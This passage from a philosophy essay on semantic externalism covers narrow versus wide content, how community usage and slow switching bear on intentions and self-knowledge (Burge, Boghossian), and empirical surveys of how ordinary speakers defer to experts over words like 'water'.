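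### Whether psychology needs narrow content

Fodor argued in 1987 that a scientific psychology has to ignore differences between duplicates, because sciences classify things by their causal powers and duplicates have the same causal powers. He illustrated this with a deliberately silly theory in which every particle in the universe is an H-particle when a certain dime is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. Turning over the dime would reclassify every particle without changing what any of them could do. Fodor thought it was just as pointless to classify duplicates' thoughts differently because their surroundings differed.

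One objection is that duplicates behave differently, since one asks for water and the other asks for twater. Fodor replied that, by this reasoning, their brains would also have to differ, which is absurd. Egan thinks both arguments contain the same mistake. She imagines two physically identical answering machines. One belongs to a single person and plays the message "I love you". The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and plays the message "Isle of View". The machines produce the same sounds but different messages because they are in different settings, so the different messages don't prove that the machines differ inside. Likewise, the duplicates' different requests don't prove that their brains differ, or that psychology should classify their mental states differently.

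Egan also denies that science always classifies things by their internal makeup. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by origin, and biologists would treat an animal exactly like a pterodactyl as a new species if it had different ancestors. Burge similarly argued that a heart differs from an organ whose function is to pump waste, even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other.

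Burge went further and claimed that some psychology is already externalist. His main example was David Marr's theory of vision, which describes how the visual system works out three-dimensional shapes from two-dimensional images. According to Burge, the theory identifies visual states partly by what normally causes them in the outside world. Egan replies that the theory would remain true of a person who moved to a world where the same states had different causes, because her visual system would still carry out the same computations. Egan thinks Marr's descriptions of the outside world help readers see why the computations are useful in our world, but are not part of the theory.

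Egan concludes that whether psychology needs narrow classification depends on what psychologists are trying to explain. A theory of the mechanisms behind an ability will probably classify states narrowly, while a theory of how people behave in a particular environment, as in social psychology, probably won't. She argues in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) that psychologists can describe what they want to explain in wide terms and still explain it by narrow states. For example, they could describe Jane as looking for a cure for arthritis and explain her search by states that any duplicate of hers would share.

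Narrow content has lost some support. By the mid-1990s Fodor no longer thought it was important for psychology. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue in *Narrow Content* (2018) that no version of it is likely to be theoretically useful. In one of their examples, two duplicates sit in identical offices and each thinks "I am in room 250", but only one of them is right. If their thoughts have the same content, that content can be true or false only relative to a person, not of the world as a whole. Chalmers's scenarios already include a marked person and time, so this example alone doesn't refute him. But Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that narrow content would also have to be relative to other things that don't suit the purpose.

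The linguist Noam Chomsky, conversely, doubts that wide content belongs in science. In 1995 he wrote that intuitions about cases like Twin Earth are at most data for "ethnoscience", the study of how people ordinarily understand the world. The study of how people come to be in their cognitive states would "proceed along its separate course". *Character Before Content* proposes to combine Chomsky's internalist view of what sentences mean with Stalnaker's externalist view of what thoughts are about.

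Chomsky may be right that a finished science of the mind will not need to distinguish between the two fathers' hopes. But whether a daughter's illness is the one her father hoped she would avoid depends on the illness as well as on him, so we should not expect to answer that question by studying only his mind.

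## Moving between communities, and whose usage fixes an intention

Each of the two fathers spends his life among people who use "arthritis" in one way. But many people emigrate, change jobs or belong to several groups at once, and some of these groups use the same words differently. If a community's usage helps to fix what a person intends, it matters which community that is.

### Tabled papers and long thousands

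In his history of the Second World War, Winston Churchill described a misunderstanding between British and American staff officers. The British had prepared an urgent paper and told the Americans that they wanted to "table" it. In British English, to table a matter is to put it forward for discussion, but in American English it is to set the matter aside, so the Americans objected. According to Churchill, the two staffs argued long and rather bitterly before they realized that they wanted the same thing.

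The story suggests that belonging to different communities did not give these officers different intentions. Every officer knew what he wanted to happen to the paper. If someone had explained American usage to a British officer, he would have changed the word and kept the plan, like the client who said "widow" for "willow". Similarly, when an officer who has served in both countries and knows both senses asks to table a report, her intention depends on whether she wants to discuss it today. Her two communities affect only how well other people understand her.

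Even number words can vary in meaning from place to place. In *Smith v. Wilson* (1832), an English court interpreting the lease of a rabbit warren allowed evidence that "a thousand" rabbits meant 1,200 by local custom. Under that custom, a tenant who promised to leave ten thousand rabbits on the land had promised to leave twelve thousand. *United States v. Robinson et al* treats the decision as extreme because the custom contradicted the express words of the contract. But a Missouri court relied on it in *Soutier v. Kellerman*, where witnesses testified that lumber dealers counted two packs of a certain size as a thousand shingles, however many pieces the packs held.

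In *Hurst v. W.J. Lake & Co*, VanHofwegen describes a similar dispute that reached the Oregon Supreme Court in 1932. A company had agreed to buy horse-meat scraps at $50 a ton, or $45 if they contained less than 50 percent protein. The scraps contained between 49.53 and 49.96 percent, and the company paid the lower price. The seller argued that both parties belonged to a trade group whose members treated anything from 49.5 percent up as 50 percent. The court allowed him to rely on this usage.

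People in such trades also speak ordinary English. A warrener might count his rabbits in twelve hundreds and his wages in plain hundreds without confusion. So no single linguistic community's usage need apply to everything a person says. Which usage applies can depend on what he is talking about and whom he is dealing with.

These cases give social externalism little support, though, because experienced dealers know their trade's usage and can intend what it prescribes without deferring to anyone. A newcomer who signed the lease without knowing the custom might well have had ten hundreds in mind. If a court held him to twelve hundreds, its reason could be the one Davidson gave, that people are often responsible for the usual meaning of their words, whatever they were thinking.

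A better test needs speakers who can't tell the two senses apart. The philosopher Peter Ludlow offered one using the words "chicory" and "endive." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) explains that these words swap meanings between American and British English, and that the two greens seem identical to the untrained eye. Suppose an American who has shopped in both countries for years without noticing the swap writes "chicory" on her shopping list. Nothing she knows about the greens settles which one she wants. Following an American recipe would be a reason to go by American usage, but if she just fancies some chicory, there may be no fact about which green would satisfy her.

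### Slow switching

Burge described what philosophers call slow switching in his 1988 paper "Individualism and Self-Knowledge". A person moves, without realizing it, to a place where people use a word differently, and after living there long enough may come to think with the local concept.

Suppose someone carries the gardener's client in her sleep to the town where everyone uses "elm" to mean beech. The town is otherwise like her own, so she notices nothing. If she asks for an elm the next morning, an externalist will say that she still wants an elm, because she learned the word from people who used it for elms. Over the following years, she talks about "elms" with her new neighbors, reads local catalogues and relies on local nurseries. Most externalists agree that she will eventually want a beech when she says "elm", although she has felt no change. They don't say how long this takes, and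 it is hard to see how anyone could find out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* distinguishes two accounts of the outcome. On one, the new concept replaces the old. On the other, the client keeps her old concept and acquires a second one, which she can't distinguish from the first. The second account seems to fit people who go back and forth between groups better, but it makes it difficult to explain why a thought such as "I want an elm" involves one of the two concepts and not the other.

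Boghossian (1989) raises this question in a note to *Content and Self-Knowledge* and finds no simple answer. The speaker's present location can't settle it alone, because then her thoughts would change as soon as she crossed the border, and externalists deny that they do. Her words and feelings can't settle it either, because they are the same for both concepts. The origin of the particular thought might help. The old usage seems relevant if a photograph of her childhood street prompted her wish, and the new usage seems relevant if a local catalogue did. But a wish can have several origins, and externalism alone doesn't determine how to weigh them.

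### Whether a switched person knows her own mind

Boghossian used slow switching to argue that externalism makes it hard to see how people could know their own thoughts. He thought there were three ways they might do so: by inference, by looking inward, or without any evidence.

Boghossian ruled out inference as a general account of how we know our own thoughts because it leads to a regress. To infer what I believe from another belief, I must already know that I have that other belief. He also held that inspecting a thing reveals at most its intrinsic properties. If a thought's content depends on how the thinker is related to her surroundings, looking inward at the thought will not reveal that content.

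Boghossian accepted that someone can know he is holding a dime without being able to detect every imaginable counterfeit. But if there is a lot of counterfeit money in the neighborhood, he needs some way of ruling it out, even if he has never heard of the problem. Boghossian argued that switching between communities makes alternatives relevant in the same way. Once the client has moved back and forth a few times, she needs to rule out the possibility that she is thinking of the other tree, and she can't do that by reflection. It seems to follow that she doesn't know whether she wants an elm, even while she is asking for one.

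Boghossian presented the argument as a paradox, in which plausible premises lead to the unacceptable conclusion that people are ignorant of their own minds. He didn't think internalism could easily resolve it. On the most popular internalist theories, a thought's content depends on its causal role, meaning how it interacts with perception, behavior and other thoughts. People can't observe that role just by having the thought, any more than they can observe the thought's relations to the outside world.

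Jackman argues in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that internalists have more trouble accounting for self-knowledge than externalists do. Those who give Burge's patient a private concept of tharthritis have to say that, once he accepts the doctor's correction, he is wrong about what he believed an hour ago. Since people accept corrections far more often than they unknowingly change communities, on this view they would very often be ignorant of their own thoughts. An externalist can also explain the client's ignorance by pointing to something she doesn't know about her surroundings, but the patient's mistake can't be explained this way because he has no such false belief about the world.

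### How common switching is

One reply to Boghossian is that people aren't actually moved to duplicate towns, so ordinary thinkers have no switches to rule out. Ludlow answered in 1995 that switches are common if externalism is true, because people constantly move between social groups that attach different meanings to the same word. Besides the salad greens, he used the example of "pragmatism", which means different but superficially similar doctrines in different philosophical circles. He also extended the comparison with counterfeit money. If fakes are common enough, they are a relevant possibility even for someone whose own coins are all genuine. In the same way, if switches are common enough, people would have to rule them out even for words whose content has never changed.

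Keith Butler argued in 1997 that products create the same problem. Suppose a brand of cola has slightly different recipes in Europe and the United States, and a traveler who drinks it in both places can't taste the difference. According to Butler, externalism implies that she has two concepts of cola and can't tell which she is using. Jackman replies that a brand name picks out whatever a certain company makes, so both drinks belong to the same kind, and the traveler would have two concepts only if an unrelated company in Europe had happened to choose the same name.

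Jackman also doubts that travel changes people's concepts as readily as Ludlow's argument requires. An American in London may be willing to let an Englishman correct her use of "chicory", but only because she doesn't know that the word means something else there. If she knew, she would stick to American usage. Jackman thinks her willingness to be corrected is not enough to change what she is thinking of, although talking about chicory a great deal in England, and never at home, might be. Someone who moves between groups every day is also unlikely to undergo slow switching, since externalists usually hold that quick moves don't change content.

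Ludlow's examples show that usage differs between real groups, but not how often someone stays among new speakers long enough, understands the word poorly enough, and also fails to notice the difference. With "table", the difference would rarely go unnoticed, because a newcomer soon sees whether people start discussing the item or put it away. Ted Warfield made a different reply, that even frequent switches would show only that people in our world lack this kind of self-knowledge, not that externalism rules it out. His reply is logically correct, but it doesn't help an externalist who wants to maintain that we do know what we are thinking.

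### Burge's reply

Burge defended the idea that people can know some of their thoughts without evidence. He considered judgments about a thought the person is having at that moment. Suppose the client judges, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that elms are handsome." She can't make this judgment without thinking that elms are handsome, because that thought is part of the judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares this to writing. Anyone who writes the sentence "I am thinking that water is wet" has also written "water is wet".

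Her judgment about what she is thinking is therefore true whenever she makes it. In Burge's words, which Jackman quotes, it "simply inherits the content of the first order thought". The same facts determine both that her thought is about elms and that her judgment is about thinking of elms. If years in a new community change the content of the thought, they also change the content of the judgment.

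| When she judges "I am thinking that elms are handsome" | What she is thinking | What she judges that she is thinking |
|---|---|---|
| before the move | that elms are handsome | that elms are handsome |
| the morning after | that elms are handsome | that elms are handsome |
| after many years | that beeches are handsome | that beeches are handsome |

The second and third columns agree in every row, although she never investigates how anyone uses the word. Burge compared this to perception, since a person can know what she sees without first studying the conditions that make seeing possible.

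He also thought that self-knowledge is in one way more secure than perception. Larkin's *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* explains Burge's notion of a brute error, a mistake that involves no carelessness, malfunction or irrationality. Someone who takes a perfect wax apple for a real one makes a brute error, because the apple's nature doesn't depend on what she thinks it is. But when the client judges that she is having a certain thought, that thought is part of her judgment, so she can't mistake it for another.

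### How far the reply goes

Burge's reply covers only a thought that a person is having at the moment she judges that she is having it. Boghossian objected that this leaves out most of what people know about themselves. A person can judge that she wants or fears something when she doesn't, so these judgments don't guarantee their own truth. Neither does "I just now thought that elms are handsome", since the earlier thought is no longer part of the judgment. Burge agreed that he had described only a basic kind of self-knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he later argued that people are entitled to rely on many other judgments about their own attitudes, because they could not examine their own reasoning critically without those judgments.

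Intentions fall outside the basic cases. The client might think she intends to plant an elm and be wrong, perhaps because she is only daydreaming. But she would be wrong about whether she has the intention, not about which tree it concerns. If she has only one concept that goes with the word "elm", she has to use it when she attributes an intention to herself, and the same concept would occur in the intention. Externalism therefore gives her no new way to be wrong about the tree. The reply is less secure if she has acquired a second concept without losing the first, because she might then intend to plant one kind of tree and attribute to herself an intention to plant the other.

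Another of Boghossian's objections concerns memory. Burge admitted that if the client later learned of the moves and asked whether she had been thinking of elms or beeches last year, she might be unable to answer. Boghossian found this puzzling, because if she knew something last year and has forgotten nothing, she should still know it today. We can suppose that her memory is perfect, so the only explanation is that she never knew.

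Anthony Brueckner answers that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Suppose a driver knows that she has seen a barn, and then enters a county full of fake barns that look real from the road. She remembers everything, but she may no longer know that there is a barn nearby, because she can't rule out the fakes. A switch could undermine the client's knowledge in a similar way. This reply weakens Boghossian's argument, but Brueckner thereby concedes that a person's knowledge of her past thoughts depends on where she has been since.

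Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens distinguish knowing what one is thinking from being able to tell that thought apart from a similar one. If Burge's reply is right, the client has the knowledge but lacks the ability. Some philosophers think she needs both, at least once she knows about the moves and recognizes that her words have two possible interpretations. But she could never tell elms from beeches anyway, so it isn't very surprising that she can't tell a wish for one from a wish for the other by reflection alone.

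Memory matters more for intentions than for passing thoughts, because people often form intentions long before they act on them. Suppose the client resolved, before she moved, to plant an elm when her daughter turned ten. When the birthday comes, years after the move, she remembers her resolution, orders what the local nursery calls an "elm", and plants a beech. Has she done what she intended?

Ludlow once held that a memory takes its content from the surroundings in which the person recalls it. If stored intentions work the same way, the client's intention gradually became an intention to plant a beech, and she has fulfilled it. Burge thinks that memory normally preserves the original content. On his view she intended to plant an elm, so she has failed without knowing it. Ludlow defended his view by pointing out that a memory is useful only if it bears on a person's present surroundings.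 Someone who learned that she could drown in water needs to remember, after moving to Twin Earth, that she can drown in XYZ. That is a good reason to want warnings to adapt, but it doesn't apply to resolutions. If the client had promised her daughter an elm like the one at their old house, an adapting memory would have changed her promise without her consent.

Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, argues that on Burge's view, switching can also prevent people from knowing their own reasons for a belief. Suppose the client remembers that elms did badly in the clay at her old house, and concludes that the "elm" in the local catalogue will do badly in clay. If her memory concerns elms and her conclusion concerns beeches, the reasoning is invalid, but she can't discover this by thinking it over. Burge's reply doesn't help, because it covers one thought at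 a time and her mistake is in the connection between two.

### Knowing a content without modeling what fixes it

Burge's reply is a counterexample to step 3 of the four-step argument, the principle that to know a content, one must model whatever fixes it. The client knows what she is thinking at that moment, at least in Burge's basic sense of knowing, without any model of the neighbors whose usage fixes the content of her thought.

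Boghossian rejected the principle too, although he thought Burge's account failed. He pointed out that a coin's roundness depends on how the molecules at its edge are arranged, yet people know that coins are round without knowing anything about molecules. His argument relied on the weaker claim that nobody can detect a relational property by inspection alone. So the two main opponents in the debate over self-knowledge agree that step 3 is false as a general principle.

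Boghossian's weaker claim also creates no great difficulty for a listener, who was never limited to inspecting the speaker's thoughts. Boghossian discussed how people know that a coin is worth ten cents. Its value depends on social and economic facts that no one can see in the metal, but the coin is stamped "ten cents", and anyone who knows which value goes with that stamp can infer what the coin is worth. He then imagined a currency in which all coins look alike and a coin's value depends on which mint produced it. To know the value of such a coin, one would have to know something about its history.

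A word that two groups use differently, such as "table", resembles one of those identical coins. But something else about the speaker, such as an accent, a spelling or a return address, can usually serve as the stamp and indicate which group's usage to apply. A listener from the speaker's own group doesn't need such a clue. If a gardener uses "elm" as his client does, he can report that she wants an elm, and his word will apply to the same trees as hers. He would misunderstand only if he applied his own usage to the words of someone from the other town.

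An invented example illustrates how little a listener may need when usages do differ. A secretary in a joint British and American office receives an unsigned note that reads, "Please table the item on harbour defences." From experience, she puts the probability that the writer follows British usage at 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for American usage. She then notices the spelling "harbour". She estimates that a writer who follows British usage would spell the word that way with probability 0.9, and a writer who follows American usage with probability 0.05. By Bayes's rule, the probability of British usage given the spelling is:

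(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.54 / 0.56 ≈ 0.96

The secretary can now be fairly confident that the writer wants the item discussed. She has identified the writer's community without a detailed model of it. She needed to know both senses of "table", but not how they diverged, whom the British regard as authorities on procedure, or what else they say differently. She also needed a rough idea of how many people in the office follow each usage, and two estimates about spelling. If she had known only the American sense, she would still have worked out from the spelling where the writer came from, but she would have put the item away.

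Her estimate also assumes that the spelling indicates how the writer uses "table". If a typist put every note into British spelling, "harbour" would be equally likely from either group, and the probability would stay at 0.6. A British writer who expected an American reader might also have used "table" in the American sense. In either case, the secretary would do better to ask whether the writer wants to discuss the item today.

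## Surveys of how ordinary speakers use and defer over words

Putnam and Burge expected readers to share their judgments about imagined cases, for example that Oscar's word "water" does not apply to XYZ, but neither checked whether ordinary speakers agree. *Essentialism, word use, and concepts* (Braisby, Franks and Hampton, 1996) quotes the philosopher George Bealer on such judgments: "Without these intuitions Putnam would have no argument." Deference is easier to check because it is a claim about what people do. The client's wish depends on other people's usage only if she would let them settle what counts as an elm.

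Most of the research tests psychological essentialism, the intuitive belief that categories such as "tiger" or "gold" have an underlying reality beyond surface appearances (Gelman 2025, *Childhood Essentialism*). People who believe this have a reason to defer to experts, who know more about that underlying reality. But Braisby and colleagues point out that externalism doesn't require essences, citing Burge as an example. Surveys about water therefore bear more directly on Putnam's argument than on Burge's.

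### Tea, tears and robot cats

If people apply "water" to whatever is mostly H2O, their estimates of how much H2O a liquid contains should predict whether they call it water. Malt's *Water Is Not H2O* (1994) tested this in four experiments with 159 undergraduates and found that the estimates predicted usage poorly. Tobia, Newman and Knobe report in *Water is and is not H2O* that Malt's participants thought tea was 91% H2O and salt water only 83%. The participants thought tears contained more H2O than pond water, but were less likely to count tears as a type of water. A liquid's use, location and source also seemed to affect whether they called it water.

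Malt's findings are weaker evidence against Putnam than they first appear. Someone who calls a drink "tea" need not deny that it is mostly water, since "tea" is the more informative answer. Malt also asked which sentences sounded acceptable, and the answers suggested that "water" may have two senses, one that fits the essentialist view and another, in common use, that covers mixtures with varying amounts of H2O.

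Braisby and colleagues tested Putnam's judgments more directly, with 28 London undergraduates in one experiment and 37 in another. The participants read stories about seven kinds: cats, water, tigers, gold, bronze, lemons and oaks. In one story, which Putnam had invented, scientists discover that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. Putnam held that they would still be cats. Participants then judged pairs of statements such as these about a pet named Tibby:

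- Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal.
- Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars.

On Putnam's view, the first statement is true and the second is false. Across the seven kinds, participants gave both of these answers 58% of the time in the first experiment and 76% in the second. They called both statements true or both false in 31% of cases in the first experiment and 15% in the second. Braisby and colleagues inferred that a word like "cat" has several senses, so that someone can rationally accept both statements. But when asked, 27 of the 37 participants in the second experiment said that nobody could give such answers consistently.

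The wording may explain some of the apparent contradictions. The second half of "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot" is true in the story, so some people could have marked the whole statement true for that reason. Taken alone, the first statement was accepted in about 87% of answers in one experiment and 90% in the other. The results fit Putnam's view less well when only one animal turns out to be a robot and all other cats are mammals. He would say that this animal was never a cat, but about half the answers in each experiment accepted that the odd one out still belonged to its kind.

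Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009), in *Psychological essentialism and semantic externalism*, argued that this study failed to undermine externalism. They ran two experiments and concluded that ordinary speakers believe in an external essence, which determines what their words refer to. They rejected both internalism and a hybrid theory. Later work by Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), had more mixed results. In three experiments, they found that people treat both appearance and underlying nature as central. People's judgments also varied by degree with how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. This is a problem for any theory on which a liquid either has the right hidden structure or is not water at all.

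### Whether "water" has two senses

Most surveys make people choose between saying that XYZ is water and saying that it isn't. In a 2018 study by Corcoran, which Tobia and colleagues describe, average ratings fell near the middle of the scale because many participants leaned strongly one way and many others strongly the other. Tobia and colleagues suspected that individuals could see both sides, so they added a third option, which said that there is a sense in which the liquid is water, but that ultimately, considering what it really means to be water, there is a sense in which it is not truly water at all.

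The researchers recruited 600 people online and analyzed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read about one supposed sample of gold, a tiger or water from Twin Earth. The sample always had the wrong inner structure, but for some participants it looked just like the real thing and for others it didn't.

| Sample from Twin Earth | Belongs to the kind in one sense but not in another | Belongs | Does not belong |
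|---|---|---|---|
| gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| gold, different appearance | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| tiger, different appearance | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter of the participants gave Putnam's answer, that the liquid that looks like water (XYZ) is not water. But counting those who chose the third option, 79% accepted that it is not water in at least some sense. Some participants who agreed with Putnam could have chosen the third option, since it describes the chemical sense as what it "really means" to be water, and Putnam himself allowed that people might call XYZ "water" when they use it as water.

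Tobia and colleagues consider whether people meant only that XYZ is water loosely speaking. They find this less plausible because people accept similar statements about a mother who has no feelings for her children, and she is clearly a mother in a literal sense. XYZ could also be a borderline case, like a man of five feet eleven who is tall in a way and not tall in a way. A separate group of 182 people rated their agreement with each half of the statement from 1 to 7. For the look-alikes, the average was 4.73 that they belonged to the kind in a sense and 4.39 that in a sense they did not. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4, so they don't rule out the borderline reading.

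People's judgments also depended on the purpose of the classification. Tobia and colleagues told another 456 participants about either a university that had to provide students with water for a science test or a town that restricted home pools of water. Those told about the town were more willing to call XYZ water. In a more realistic example, people were more willing to call a genetically modified fish "salmon" when it was for sale at a farmers' market than when it was for use in a laboratory. This held for 150 people online and for 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so careless reading probably doesn't explain it.

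These effects were modest, accounting for roughly 4 to 7 percent of the variation in ratings, but they suggest that whether something fulfills a request can depend on the purpose of the request. If a cook and a geneticist both ask for salmon, a fish from the laboratory may be what the cook wanted but not what the geneticist wanted.

### How far people follow experts

In a 1990 study, Malt described objects that seemed halfway between two categories and asked people how they would decide which category applied. When the object was a natural kind, such as a tree between an oak and a maple, 75% chose to ask an expert. When it was an artifact, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63% chose "call it whichever you want". This fits Putnam's view that "chair" shows no division of linguistic labor. But people who want an expert's opinion may not accept it.

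Braisby (2001), in *Deference in Categorisation*, tested whether ordinary speakers defer to experts. He asked psychology students to imagine buying an apple, a potato, a salmon or a chicken and then learning from the packaging that it had undergone some genetic change. It still looked, smelled and tasted normal. He told 90 students what most biologists said about whether it was still, for example, an apple, and told another 62 what most shoppers said. The table gives the percentage of answers that the food was still an apple, potato, salmon or chicken.

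| Genetic change | Biologists say yes | Biologists say no | Shoppers say yes | Shoppers say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "genetically modified", with no details | 87.5% | 24.4% | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| half its genetic material from the same broad group (for salmon, other fish) | 85.8% | 23.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| half its genetic material from outside that group | 62.9% | 27.3% | 44.3% | 31.2% |

In the first row, the biologists' verdict shifted the answers by about 63 percentage points and the shoppers' verdict by about 23. The biologists' effect fell to about 36 points when half the genetic material came from outside the group. Even then, many students accepted the biologists' word that the thing was still an apple or a salmon, but more than a third did not. One student objected that biologists don't get to define an apple, and that what matters is "how it looks and tastes to non-experts".

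Braisby (2003), in *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds*, counted how many individuals deferred consistently, which group percentages don't show. In this similar study of water, salt, soap and vitamin C, each student considered every substance twice, once with a positive verdict from chemists and once with a negative one. Of 60 students, 30 followed the chemists every time, 6 never changed their answers, 1 always disagreed with the chemists, and 23 were inconsistent. When a different 60 students heard from shoppers instead, only 9 followed them every time.

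Braisby counts the shoppers' influence as evidence against essentialism, because shoppers know no more than anyone else about chemical structure. But it is not evidence against social externalism. Burge's patient is held to the ordinary meaning of "arthritis", which dictionaries record and informed laypeople know. A student who lets shoppers decide whether a modified potato is still a potato may be treating them as authorities on how people use the word. Or some students may have just gone along with whatever the story suggested. Seeing opposite verdicts on the same item could have encouraged this, although the instructions told them to judge each story separately.

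These experiments also don't distinguish two reasons for following a chemist. A participant might think the chemist has found out something about the liquid that bears on whether it is water, or might think that whatever chemists call "water" is water. The participant relies on chemists' usage to settle what the word applies to only in the second case. To separate the two reasons, researchers would have to tell participants everything about the liquid and vary only what other people call it.

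People may not be good judges of how much they rely on others. Kominsky and Keil (*Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings*, 2014) found in two studies that children and adults, especially young children, overestimate their knowledge of word meanings. A third study showed that adults know they could get this knowledge from outside sources, and a fourth ruled out general overconfidence as the explanation. *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* describes a similar pattern for knowledge in general, in which people know little outside their own specialties but overlook how much they depend on others. So a customer who sincerely says she knows what a sofa is may still depend on other people to tell sofas from wide armchairs. Her reaction to being corrected would be better evidence of this dependence than her own estimate of her knowledge.

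### Names across cultures

The best-known dispute over surveys of this kind began with proper names. Kripke imagined a speaker whose only belief about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem. In the story, Gödel actually stole the proof from a man named Schmidt. According to descriptivism, a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers associate with it, so this speaker's use of "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt. Kripke thought it obvious that the name still refers to Gödel.

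In 2004, Edouard Machery and colleagues put versions of Kripke's story to undergraduates in New Jersey and Hong Kong. Slightly more than half of the American students' answers agreed with Kripke's, compared with about a third of the Hong Kong students' answers. Many people took this as evidence that philosophers had mistaken a local intuition for a universal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that externalist judgments about content might be equally local. The disagreement among the American students is at least as awkward for Kripke, because he was presumably describing how speakers of his own language use names.

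Max Deutsch pointed out that students could have taken the question of whom a speaker is "talking about" to mean whom he has in mind, instead of whom the name refers to. Genoveva Martí objected that the survey asked students for theories about reference instead of observing how they used names. Machery and two colleagues responded by asking people in India, Mongolia and France whether statements containing such a name were true, and found that the answers largely agreed with people's judgments about reference. *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Koch and Wiegmann 2022) lists several later studies that also found differences between cultures.

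Genone and Lombrozo reported in 2012 that the same individuals relied on both descriptions and causal history when judging what a concept refers to, so the differences need not mean that some people are descriptivists and others are not. They found no reliable difference between natural kinds and kinds defined by convention. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argued in 2016 that natural kind terms are ambiguous between a descriptive and a causal-historical reading. On their view, as Tobia and colleagues explain it, people "readily switch back and forth", and the context determines which reading applies. If so, a survey that permits only one answer may partly measure which reading the story suggested.

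### Words that change what they refer to

Koch and Wiegmann examined whether a word's reference can change while its speakers intend to keep using it as they always have. The same question arises for the client who moves to a town where people call beeches "elms". Suppose that travelers from Earth settle on an uninhabited Twin Earth in the 18th century and call the local liquid, XYZ, "water", intending to use the word as before. On Kripke's account, that intention should preserve the word's original reference. The British philosopher Gareth Evans held that reference depends instead on the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with a word. On his view, the settlers' word should come to refer to XYZ as their beliefs come to derive from it.

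In pilot studies, Koch and Wiegmann found that some people called a statement true merely because the speaker believed it, while others judged whether it would be true on Earth today. The researchers therefore trained participants before the main experiments. One exercise described a woman who tells a friend that tomatoes are on special offer, unaware that the offer has just ended, and asked whether what she says is literally true. After this training, 200 native English speakers judged a story about "water" and another 200 judged one about "salt". The results indicated that both words can change their reference even if nobody intends them to. Koch and Wiegmann also found externalist judgments more common than earlier studies had suggested, so some of the earlier disagreement may have come from misread questions.

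The result supports externalists who think that the client will eventually want a beech when she asks for an "elm". But the settlers' planet has no other speakers, so the liquid caused the change, and the experiments don't show that new neighbors would have the same effect. Evans also thought that reference seldom shifts directly from one thing to another. He held that once information from the old and new sources has mixed, a name may refer to neither, and that this confusion can last as long as a substantial amount of the old information survives. If the same applies to the client, then for years after the move there might be no fact about which tree she wanted.

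### Putting Burge's cases to ordinary speakers

Researchers have studied words like "arthritis" and "sofa" much less than "water" and "gold". *Empirical investigation of indexical externalism about "social-kind" terms* comes closest to Burge's concerns. It tests whether people defer over terms for social phenomena as they do over terms for natural kinds. If they do, they may think that what such a word applies to can be discovered, even when philosophers regard its meaning as purely conventional.

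Even clear evidence of deference would not decide between Burge and his opponents. Chalmers, for example, accepts that the patient defers, and describes the patient's narrow content as roughly "whatever those I got the word from use it for". A more direct test would change only the speaker's community. Researchers could describe the client's request to two groups of participants in the same words, but tell one group that her neighbors use "elm" for elms and the other that they use it for beeches. They would then ask both groups whether planting a beech gave her what she wanted.

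If the two groups answered alike, it would be hard to argue that ordinary reports of people's wishes depend on common usage. If they answered differently, that would give some support to Burge's account of those reports, although Loar could still say that the reports leave out the client's psychological content. Varying what the client wants the tree for would also be useful, because purpose affected people's judgments about water and salmon.

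### Whether the answers bear on content

Braisby and colleagues concede that no survey can refute the claim that natural kinds have essences, because the claim is about the world and not about people's beliefs. They argue only that surveys can undermine an argument that appeals to shared judgments. Someone might object that what people would say about robot cats doesn't reliably predict how they would talk if they actually discovered some. Braisby and colleagues answer that nobody can check this until such a discovery occurs. The objection would also count against Putnam, whose own judgments were about the same imaginary discoveries.

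Externalists can instead deny that their arguments depend on majority opinion. Deutsch argues that surveys miss the point because philosophers support their verdicts with reasons. This is partly true of Burge, who supported his description of the patient by discussing how the patient responds to correction and why other descriptions fail. But he also relied on how we ordinarily report people's beliefs, and the evidence for that has to include what ordinary speakers say. Jylkkä (2008) connects reference more closely to psychology, arguing that judgments about reference are a kind of categorization judgment. On this view, the concepts that psychologists study determine what words refer to.

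The philosopher Robert Cummins thinks we need empirical research, not thought experiments, to discover the nature of belief, since the best psychological theories might use a notion of content that conflicts with our intuitions. If he is right, asking several hundred people about Twin Earth is not much better for learning about belief than asking one philosopher.

Social externalists can also reply that a community's usage helps determine what its members think about, so surveying that usage is a way to find out the content of their thoughts. Someone who thinks hidden structure alone fixes reference can't give this reply. If most English speakers use "water" in two senses, Putnam may have been wrong about that word, but the speakers around Oscar could still determine which senses are available to him. The two-sense finding is therefore compatible with step 1 of the four-step argument, the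 claim that a community's usage partly fixes what its members intend.

The findings on deference are harder for them to accommodate. Only half of Braisby's students deferred to the chemists every time. Many of the others deferred about some substances but not others, with no pattern in which ones. Deference seems to be common, but it varies from person to person and word to word, so a gardener could not safely assume that his client would let a botanist overrule her about what counts as an elm.

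## Language models that learned their words from a community

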